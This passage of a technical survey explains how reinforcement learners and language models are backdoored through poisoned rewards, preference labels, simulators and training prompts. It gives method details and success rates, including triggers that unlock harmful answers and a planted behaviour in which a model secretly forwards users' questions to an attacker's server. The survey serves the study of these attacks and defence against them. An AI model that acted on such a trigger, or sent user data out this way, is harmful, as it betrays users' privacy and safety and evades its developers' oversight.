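| Task and attacker's goal | Predicted attackable: cost, behaviour | Predicted robust: cost, behaviour |
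|---|---|---|
| Simulated cheetah, run backwards | 100%, 100% | 94%, 91% |
| Mountain car, climb the wrong hill | 100%, 98% | 92%, 88% |
| Pendulum, hold it at 90 degrees | 100%, 97% | 95%, 93% |
| Frozen lake (a grid), miss the goal | 100%, 98% | 100%, 93% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the test clearly does better than chance. It is less reliable when it predicts that an environment is robust. In 12% of the mountain-car versions it classified as robust, the learner still showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

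This does not contradict the theorem, in which an attack succeeds only if the learner takes the target action in every state that the target policy reaches. In the experiment, a mountain car counted as poisoned if its average position was on the wrong side of the start. A real attacker might also be satisfied with a rough imitation of the target policy. The researchers describe an extended test for an attacker who would accept any of several actions in a state, as long as the choice doesn't change which states the learner can reach.

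The result also depends on the learned features. It shows only that one learned version of the cheetah task resists poisoning toward one target policy, so a developer cannot conclude that the task itself is safe. Retraining the features could reverse the result.

In a further experiment with artificial MDPs, the researchers added noise to the test's inputs. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the test's answer, but even a little noise in the features often did. Noise in the reward weights mattered mainly when the true margin was within 0.1 of zero. At the highest noise level, the test was right in 60% of those cases and at least 98% of the others.

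### Robust data sets in supervised learning

Some data sets also resist poisoning when the learner has no defence. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers after adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The best attacks raised the error rate by less than 4 percentage points when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, by about 9 points when it was to tell dogs from fish, and by more than 30 points on a collection of emails from the company Enron.

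For two classes with bell-shaped distributions, Suya and colleagues proved that a linear classifier resists poisoning if the classes are far apart, each has little spread, and the attacker is limited to a small range of valid examples. When the classes are far apart, the boundary can move a long way before it misclassifies many examples. The limit on valid examples has the same role as the limit on rewards in Rangi and colleagues' counterexample. Better features can also make a supervised learner more robust, much as they can change whether a linear MDP is attackable. But robustness in supervised learning is a matter of degree, whereas the tests for bandits and linear MDPs give a yes-or-no answer about how the attack cost grows.

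*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a data set of N. With 50,000 examples and n = 500, that limit is on the order of 100. If the conjecture is right, the best defences force an attacker to poison a fixed share of the data, however large the data set grows. In an intrinsically robust environment, the amount of poisoning an attacker needs also grows in proportion to the data, while in an attackable one the necessary share shrinks towards zero. The conjecture is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of documents can poison language models of very different sizes, because those models had no such defence.

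Exact answers can be harder to calculate for supervised learners. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who flips training labels to change the prediction for one chosen example. They proved that finding the smallest number of flips that could work is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead. The test for linear MDPs avoids this difficulty partly because rewards can change by any amount, whereas a label is either flipped or not. The test also has an easier task, because it determines only whether an attack can succeed with little poisoning, not the exact minimum required.

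## How do hidden triggers get into reinforcement learners?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by pairing a small patch with a wrong label. A reinforcement learner's records contain no labels marking an action as correct, so an attacker who adds a patch to a video game's screen image must also use the rewards to make the target action look valuable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that there is also no finished data set to edit. The learner must still perform well without the trigger, even though the false rewards train the same neural network that it uses for ordinary play.

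### False rewards of +1 and −1

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in programs that learned six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a corner of the screen. Whenever the attacker added the patch during training, they also set the reward to +1 if the learner took the target action and −1 otherwise. In a stronger version, the attacker also replaced the learner's action, choosing the target action half of the time.

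The penalty is necessary because the learner compares each action with the average for that state. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, the target action would be no better than average, so training would not favor it.

The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%. The trained programs then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present, and played about as well as unpoisoned programs when it was absent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the patch was tested on both kinds of program. With it on the screen, an unpoisoned program lasted an average of 723 states before losing a life, while a poisoned one lasted 24, or 26 if the attacker had not changed any actions during training.

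### Small changes to observations

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley and colleagues leave the rewards and actions alone and make barely visible changes to the screen images. They use gradient alignment, a method from supervised poisoning. A gradient determines how a training step changes the learner's parameters. The attacker calculates the gradient g₁ for ordinary training, and the gradient g₂ that would make the learner more likely to take the target action when the trigger appears. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of some training images to minimise

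1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| · |g₂|).

This is 0 when both gradients point in the same direction, so that ordinary training on the altered images also teaches the target action.

One trigger was a faint watermark over a quarter of the screen. In Breakout, the attacker altered 5% of the training data, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The programs then took the target action 97–99.5% of the time when the watermark appeared, and their normal scores fell only slightly.

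In Seaquest, a harder game with 18 actions, the trigger was a specific game state that had not come up in training. The attacker altered 25% of the data. In this state, unpoisoned programs usually moved up and right while firing. Their average score was 1,696.

| Target action | Colour changes up to 1: success, normal score | Colour changes up to 8: success, normal score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 77%, 1,126 | 93%, 948 |
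| Down | 30%, 951 | 66%, 858 |
| Down-left | 79%, 927 | 85%, 842 |
| Up-right | 76%, 1,979 | 88%, 2,139 |

The attack lowered the program's score by between a third and a half of its normal level, except for up-right, which is close to what the program would have done anyway. It also altered a share of the data 1,000 times as large as TrojDRL did, though the games and algorithms differ.

When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes to the training data from a separate program instead of the learner's own parameters, their attack on Breakout failed for all four actions, even when they altered all of the data.

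### Why a fixed reward can fail

TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 do not depend on what happens after the triggered step. Suppose a learner first chooses between "stop" and "go". Stopping ends the attempt with no reward. Going earns nothing at first, but from the second step onwards the learner earns 1 per step forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, those later rewards are worth 10 at the second step, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the first. The attacker wants the learner to stop if it sees the trigger at the first step.

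| Rewards at the triggered step | Value of stopping | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| +1 for stopping, −1 for going | 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| +5 for stopping, −5 for going | 5 | −5 + 9 = 4 |
| +1 for stopping, −9 for going | 1 | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Rewards of +1 and −1 are too small to outweigh the later rewards. Rewards of +5 and −5 are large enough here, but they would also fail if γ were 0.99, because going would then be worth 99.

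A very large fixed reward can damage normal performance, because the learner starts to seek out the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.5% of steps and the learner earns 40 each time it responds with the target action. Every extra step then earns an average of 0.2. If reaching a goal earns 10 and γ is 0.99, arriving one step later lowers the discounted value of that reward by only about 0.1, so the learner gains by taking a detour. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses two small environments to prove that fixed rewards can fail in both of these ways.

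Both failures also occur in practice. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards of +1 and −1 on 11 tasks. In a simulated hopping robot, the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time, but normal performance fell to 44%. In a chase game with several learners, normal performance was unaffected, but the backdoor worked only 2.8% of the time.

UNIDOOR adjusts the false reward during training. The attacker first lets the learner make some progress on its real task, then raises the false reward if the backdoor is developing too slowly and lowers it if normal performance suffers. On average, the backdoor worked 85% of the time and normal performance was 94%, compared with 58% and 91% for fixed false rewards. There is no mathematical proof that the method works, and in the chase game the backdoor worked only 62–78% of the time, depending on the learning algorithm.

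### Rewards that depend on later returns

SleeperNets instead calculates how large the false reward has to be. At a triggered step, the attacker sets the reward to

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state s′ under the learner's current policy. The subtraction cancels everything the learner earns later. In the example, the state after going is worth 10, so the attacker sets the reward for going to −9, as in the last row of the table. The target action always comes out ahead by 1, however large the later rewards are.

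The attacker also has to stop the trigger from affecting earlier decisions. The first step is now worth 1 with the trigger and 9 without it, so the learner might avoid situations where the trigger could appear. To prevent this, the attacker adds 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to the reward just before the triggered step.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved two theorems about the poisoned environment:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action there.
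- A policy is optimal in the ordinary states exactly when it is optimal there in the original environment.

The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, and that the attacker knows V. They also concern optimal policies, which a learner with a neural network may not find. In practice, the attacker waits until an attempt is over and estimates V from the rewards that followed each state. This requires access to the computer where the learner trains.

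The table compares SleeperNets with the version of TrojDRL that doesn't change actions. The last column gives the poisoned learner's score when the trigger is absent, as a percentage of an unpoisoned learner's score, capped at 100%.

| Task | Largest share of states poisoned | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | SleeperNets normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
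| Q*bert (Atari game) | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 0.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Merging on a motorway | 0.5% | 57.2% | 100% | 99.0% |

In car racing, TrojDRL also reduced the normal score to 27%. The term in SleeperNets that cancels later rewards makes a difference only in some environments. Without it, SleeperNets succeeded only 22% of the time in car racing, but 100% of the time in Breakout and with the robot car.

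### Keeping rewards within their normal range

SleeperNets can require arbitrarily large rewards. In Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A defender could flag these values, and many learning programs already limit rewards to a fixed range.

If rewards in the stop-or-go example must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can at best make stopping worth 1 and going worth 9. The stronger version of TrojDRL forces the learner to stop during training, but this doesn't help because the learner then actually loses the later rewards. *TooBadRL* suggests using the highest reward seen early in training as the false reward. That reward looks normal but is also too small in this example.

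In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) get around the limit by falsifying the record of what the learner did. Suppose the learner chose "go" at the first step. After the attempt, the attacker adds the trigger to that step's record, changes "go" to "stop" and raises the reward to 1. According to this record, the learner stopped and still reached the second step, so stopping seems to be worth 1 + 9 = 10. Going is worth at most 9 if the attacker sets its reward to 0.

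This attack, Q-Incept, uses a separate network to estimate Q-values and mostly poisons records of actions that were much better or worse than average. Its designers proved guarantees like those for SleeperNets, assuming the attacker knows which action is best. They compared the three attacks with all rewards limited to the range seen so far.

| Task | Share of steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
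|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Merging on a motorway | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Q-Incept needed falsified actions to succeed in the network-defence task, where its success rate was below 5% without them. In the four Atari games, its normal scores ranged from 7% below to 6% above those of the unpoisoned learners in a later paper from the same group.

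Motorway merging was the hardest task to poison, although SleeperNets had reached 100% there with unlimited rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato suggest that this is partly because all the task's rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the learner for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the attempt immediately, so taking the target action loses the learner a lot of reward.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

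Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own program calculates the reward. A malicious simulator developer therefore cannot see or change the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, an attack designed for this situation.

The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and lets the learner choose again. If the learner responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. Random actions usually earn less reward than chosen ones, so the learner does best by taking the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

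In the stop-or-go example, the learner now loses almost no reward by choosing "stop", because it can then choose "go" and still get 9. If it chooses "go" straight away, the simulator picks "stop" or "go" at random, which yields 4.5 on average.

Daze succeeded 92–99% of the time on three simulated robots, with the trigger in 1% of steps. TrojDRL succeeded 20–66% of the time and SleeperNets at most 8%, but both were designed for separate actions, and Rathbun, Lin and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones. Scores on the normal task were 6% lower than without poisoning for one robot and slightly higher for the other two.

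In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, Daze succeeded 98–99.9% of the time. Its normal score in Pacman was 592, compared with 457 for Q-Incept. But the earlier Q-Incept paper reports a score of 457 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 583 at 0.3%. Daze's apparent advantage in normal performance may therefore come from comparing results at different poisoning rates.

The researchers also ran two poisoned policies on real robots. When the trigger was present, one robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs were demonstrations, and the success rates of 92% and 93% for these tasks come from the simulator.

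### Triggers made of behaviour

A trigger can be a behavior rather than a visible pattern. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch on one image, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the victim's opponent in a two-player game activates the backdoor by making a particular series of legal moves. The same paper describes an earlier attack on a traffic-control system in which the attacker's car activates the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

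Most of these attacks require access to the environment or the training process. *BAFFLE* (2022) avoids this requirement by hiding backdoors in data sets for offline learning.

The team that produced test models for TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, had early success planting simple backdoors in reinforcement learners. It then tried to build learners that behave well at first and later act against their users, and to plant backdoors in groups of learners. According to the final report, both efforts had mixed results.

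### Triggers that a robot sees through a camera

A physical trigger looks different from every angle, and a robot may also use sensors that the attacker does not control. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which only the camera could detect. Each attack poisoned 5% of the training data.

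| Attack | Success with the patch | Reached the goal without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% |
| BadRL, which poisons only the most influential states | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| DGBA, the new attack | 83.5% | 89.1% |

DGBA trains the robot on many variations of the patch and adds them only at the steps that affect training most. With a single fixed patch, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. Poisoning 15% of the data instead of 5% raised the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time when the patch was absent.

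The comparison favours DGBA in one respect. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data, but their procedure also includes training steps that push the policy directly towards the target action whenever the patch is visible. These steps supply the attacker's chosen action for each triggered image, much as a false label does in an attack on an image classifier. They require control over the training program as well as the data.

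## How does poisoning work on language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and its own behaviour determines what it learns from in only some of them. After pretraining the model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers. This is supervised learning, because the training makes the model more likely to produce each given answer.

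Later stages often use human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, a developer can train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. If r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ the score of the other one, training minimises

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the reward model scores two answers 3 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is σ(3 − 1), or 88%.

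The language model then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring answers more likely and penalises the model for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or new answers. In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer is right, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

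| Stage | One training record | Source of the answers | Closest kind of learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompt, answer | Fixed data set | Supervised learner |
| Reward model | Prompt, two answers, preference | Fixed data set | Supervised learner |
| DPO | Prompt, two answers, preference | Fixed data set | Supervised learner |
| PPO with a reward model | Prompt, answer, score | The model in training | Contextual bandit algorithm |
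| RLVR | Prompt, answer, right or wrong | The model in training | Contextual bandit algorithm, or reinforcement learner if the model uses tools |

In PPO and RLVR, the prompt corresponds to the context in a contextual bandit problem, and the answer corresponds to the arm. But the model can try only a tiny share of the possible answers, and it mostly learns about ones it was already fairly likely to give.

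### Annotators who reward harmful answers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who wants a secret word to make a chatbot obey any harmful request. The annotator writes harmful prompts that contain the word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. To simulate this, they altered part of a public Anthropic data set of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on it.

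The reward model was easy to poison. When 0.5% of its training comparisons (212) were false, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5% of test comparisons with the trigger, down from 73%. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, even when 10% of the training comparisons were false.

The language model was much harder to poison. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were false. The attacker can supply prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, but the language model writes the answers and the reward model scores them. A reward model that gives harmful answers high scores has no effect until the language model writes one. More poison helped partly because PPO reused the prompts from the comparisons, so the trigger appeared more often during training. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough if PPO went through the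 prompts twice, or if all the poison concerned one topic, such as murder.

Once learned, the backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce a backdoor this general.

These experiments used existing comparisons of answers from other models. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attack might behave differently if annotators instead compared the latest answers from the model being trained. An attacker could then look for prompts on which that model was easy to mislead.

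### Poison in more than one stage

Later training can remove a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the models obey more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further training with PPO or DPO on clean comparisons reduced that rate to nearly zero.

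Poisoning only the reward model hardly worked either, even when 5% of the comparisons were false. But the two attacks together largely succeeded, except in the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. This is probably because poisoned fine-tuning makes the model write harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the poisoned reward model gives those answers high scores. If so, poisoning only the reward model hardly works because the language model rarely produces the answers that would earn the false reward.

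This is less consistent with the earlier success at 5%. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned data in fine-tuning, which would have helped with coverage, but they report that the attack works without poisoned fine-tuning data.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor but does not remove it. But the order of the stages matters. A poisoned reward model could no longer restore the backdoor when they inserted a round of clean DPO after the poisoned fine-tuning.

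### Direct preference optimisation

DPO does not depend on which answers the model happens to write, because both answers are already in the data set. For each comparison, it calculates a margin

z = β · [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))],

and minimises −log σ(z). Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one, π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before DPO, and β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the other.

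An attacker who flips a label swaps the two answers, which changes z to −z. The loss for that comparison becomes −log σ(−z), and since σ(z) / σ(−z) = eᶻ, the flip adds exactly z to the loss. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this fact to build an attack on a simple policy in which z changes linearly with the model's parameters. Each flip therefore changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current parameters are. The attacker must choose comparisons whose vectors add up to the required total.

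Suppose there is one parameter, and three comparisons would exert forces of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 if flipped. An attacker who needs 0.07 flips the first and third. An attacker who needs 0.06 has no exact solution. With many comparisons and parameters, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard, as it is for label flips against linear classifiers. Yang and colleagues also derive a minimum number of flips and conditions under which no attack of a given size can work.

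Two search methods, tested on 50 real comparisons, both found the seven label flips that produced the target policy. But the target had been made by flipping seven labels, so the test shows that the methods can find a solution when one exists. It does not show how often one exists for a policy an attacker chooses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flips.

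For real language models, the results vary widely. Sanderson and colleagues tried different combinations of poison on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| False refusals in fine-tuning | False comparisons in DPO | Harmful requests obeyed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

They present the combination of 0.5% and 1% as a better use of a total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to data sets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, whereas half a percent of the comparisons is about 212 if they used the whole public data set. The combination therefore needs about 450 false records instead of about 640, a larger saving than the percentages show.

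In another experiment, DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons had much less effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, although both learned the false preferences almost perfectly. The share of cases in which the model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

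A possible explanation is that DPO trains only how likely one answer is relative to another. Suppose the poisoned answer's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, while the safe answer's falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The poisoned answer is now five times as likely as the safe one, but the model writes it half as often as before and usually writes something else. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the poisoned answer directly, so the model writes it more often.

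### Triggers that ordinary users might supply

A rare trigger word is easy to filter out, and no ordinary user would type it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that responds to a violent request made in an angry tone. They poisoned the data with many different angry sentences and tested the models on sentences not in the data. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers after DPO.

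| Trigger used in training | False comparisons | With a trigger from training | With an unseen angry sentence | On other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 1% | 71% | 48% | 24% |
| 100 angry sentences | 1% | 69% | 72% | 24% |
| One rare word | 10% | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| 2,000 angry sentences | 10% | 86% | 86% | 28% |

The rare-word models also gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests, although anger was not their trigger. So the fairest measure of the new attack is the increase from 48% to 72%, or from 51% to 86%. The fine-tuning data was also poisoned, which may be one reason 1% was enough here.

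### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

Experiments suggest that DPO is somewhat easier to poison than PPO. When Dutta and colleagues used PPO instead of DPO on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the attack's success rate on unseen triggers fell from 62% to 57% when 1% of the comparisons were false, and from 76% to 69% when 10% were.

The theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* seems to point the other way. It considers an attacker who can add any comparisons to a data set and wants to impose a complete target policy. For DPO, the number of comparisons the attacker must add is at least roughly

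λ · d² / 0.28 − n,

where d is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the original model, λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original, and n is the number of clean comparisons. With λ = 1 and no clean data, a distance of 10 requires about 360 comparisons and a distance of 20 about 1,440. The paper compares this minimum with a number that is sufficient against RLHF, and concludes that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves further from the original model.

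The formula subtracts n, so it gives no useful limit if the clean data set is large. More importantly, the theoretical RLHF learner finds the best policy for its reward model exactly, without having to discover good answers by writing them. Most of the poison in Rando and Tramèr's experiments lost its effect during that process of discovery. A backdoor is also a less ambitious goal than a complete policy, since the model can keep its original behaviour on nearly every prompt. The experiments are therefore the better guide to backdoors in language models.

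### Poisoned questions with an honest checker

RLVR seems to offer an attacker less to poison because it has no preference labels. For the same reason, Sanderson and colleagues regard its usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as essentially robust to preference poisoning. An attacker can still poison the prompts, which come from a data set. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by adding 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training set, without changing the answer checker.

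GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. It compares each answer's reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

An attacker can poison reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using prompts alone, because the model writes the answers that are rewarded. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker has to supply harmful text for the model to imitate. In RLVR, the attacker only needs prompts for which answers that comply with a harmful request pass the check more often than refusals do. The checker accurately tests whether the final result is right, but it tests nothing else, and the advantage applies to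 everything the model wrote, including the harmful part.

The model must already comply with harmful requests sometimes, or there would be no harmful answers to reward. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes such answers rare without eliminating them, so they turn up if the model is sampled often enough, as it is in reinforcement learning. The table shows how often five models gave harmful answers to requests with the trigger, before and after training on mathematics.

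| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training with poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The poison barely changed the models' mathematics scores. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.0 with it and 64.7 without. When Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts constant, the effect on safety stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining.

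About 50 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning had as much effect as 200 poisoned prompts in RLVR, and RLHF was the hardest of the three to poison. But the RLVR backdoor was more general. When both backdoors were trained with 200 poisoned records, the RLVR one worked 82% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of harmful task, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned one. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches the model particular pairs of prompts and answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens a variety of behaviour that the model already has. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor also became general only after PPO.

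The trigger in this attack is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to spot than a single word. The trigger also slightly weakened the model's safeguards before any poisoned training. On one standard set of harmful requests, adding the trigger raised the success rate from 2% to 18% in the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the poisoned model reached 59%.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

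The attacks on RLVR prompts poisoned the data used for reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor planted earlier, even when its prompts, rewards and program are all clean.

The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data with examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server run by the attacker and uses the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the model almost never does this, so a test at that point would probably miss it. The developer then trains the model with GRPO on ordinary questions with checkable answers. The server returns correct answers, so this training rewards the model for calling it.

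The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Before reinforcement learning, the models called the server in 0–0.2% of answers. Afterwards, they did so in 40–98% of answers on the kinds of question used in training, and in 13–30% on two sets of questions not used in training. The prompts never mentioned a server or any other tool, so the calls came from the planted examples.

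For example, suppose the model gives a group of four answers to a hard question. One answer calls the server and is right, while the other three are the model's own attempts and are wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the server | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 |
| Own attempt | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58 |
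| Own attempt | 0 | −0.58 |
| Own attempt | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the call more likely and the three attempts less likely. If one of the model's own attempts had also been right, it and the call would each have had an advantage of +1. Calls to the server become more common because the model's own attempts fail more often. On easy questions that the model always gets right, all four answers earn 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not favor the call.

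As the model becomes more likely to call the server, the call appears in more groups, and each of those groups can make it more likely still. This increase stops when nearly every answer calls the server, because the answers in a group then all earn the same reward.

This pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B. The measured share of answers that called the server stayed at 0% for the first 144 training steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Lai and colleagues also tracked the average advantage of answers with a call. It first exceeded the average for other answers around step 80 and peaked at about 0.9 around step 175. The model must have made a few calls by step 80 for this average to exist, but they were too rare to show up in the measured share.

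A developer who watched only the model's accuracy would have been misled about what it had learned. In a run with 500 poisoned examples, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of its answers that called the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the server rather than from better reasoning.

### Why some backdoors grow and others fade

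Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training almost eliminated a fine-tuned backdoor, while Lai and colleagues found that it strengthened one. The results differ because the rewards favour different behaviour. A clean reward model gives harmful answers low scores, so training suppresses a backdoor that produces them. Training with a checker that gives any correct answer full marks strengthens a backdoor that produces correct answers. Lai and colleagues expect a planted behaviour that doesn't affect the reward to stay about as rare as it was before training.

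This also differs from most reward poisoning of bandit algorithms, where the attacker falsifies rewards to make a bad arm look good. Here the rewards are accurate by the developer's measure. The attack resembles that of a malicious simulator that leaves the rewards alone, because the attacker changes what the model's actions lead to. A learner that is better at finding high rewards will find this reward sooner.

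The model still has to produce the behaviour before training can reinforce it. If it calls the server in 0.2% of answers, about 0.8% of groups of four answers contain a call. At 16 prompts per step, the setting for Qwen3-8B, such a group comes up about every eight steps. If the model calls the server in only 0.01% of answers, such a group comes up about every 156 steps, or about four times in a run of 600 steps.

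This may explain why a weaker backdoor failed. Lai and colleagues ran the same 600 steps on a model with less poison in its fine-tuning data, and the calls did not increase. They say that 2% of the weaker model's fine-tuning data was poisoned, but elsewhere they say the share was below 1% in all their experiments, so the threshold is uncertain.

Adding a trigger reduced the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed. In this version, the model calls the server only if the prompt contains a phrase that is common in multiple-choice tests. Thirty examples were enough for Qwen3-8B and nine for Claude Haiku 4.5. During reinforcement learning, the call rate on prompts with the phrase rose from about 1% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from almost 0% to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the phrase, the rates were 0% and about 7%. The phrase has to occur in the developer's training questions, because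 the model cannot be rewarded for responding to a trigger that never appears.

### What the model learns from the server

The server receives every question the model forwards, which can reveal the developer's questions during training and users' messages after release. The server's replies can also change how the model behaves when it does not call the server.

Training updates the model only on words it wrote, so the model does not learn directly from the server's text. But the server can attach a request to copy a sentence into the answer. If the model complies, the sentence becomes part of an answer with a high advantage, so training makes it more likely along with the correct result, even though the sentence itself adds nothing to the reward.

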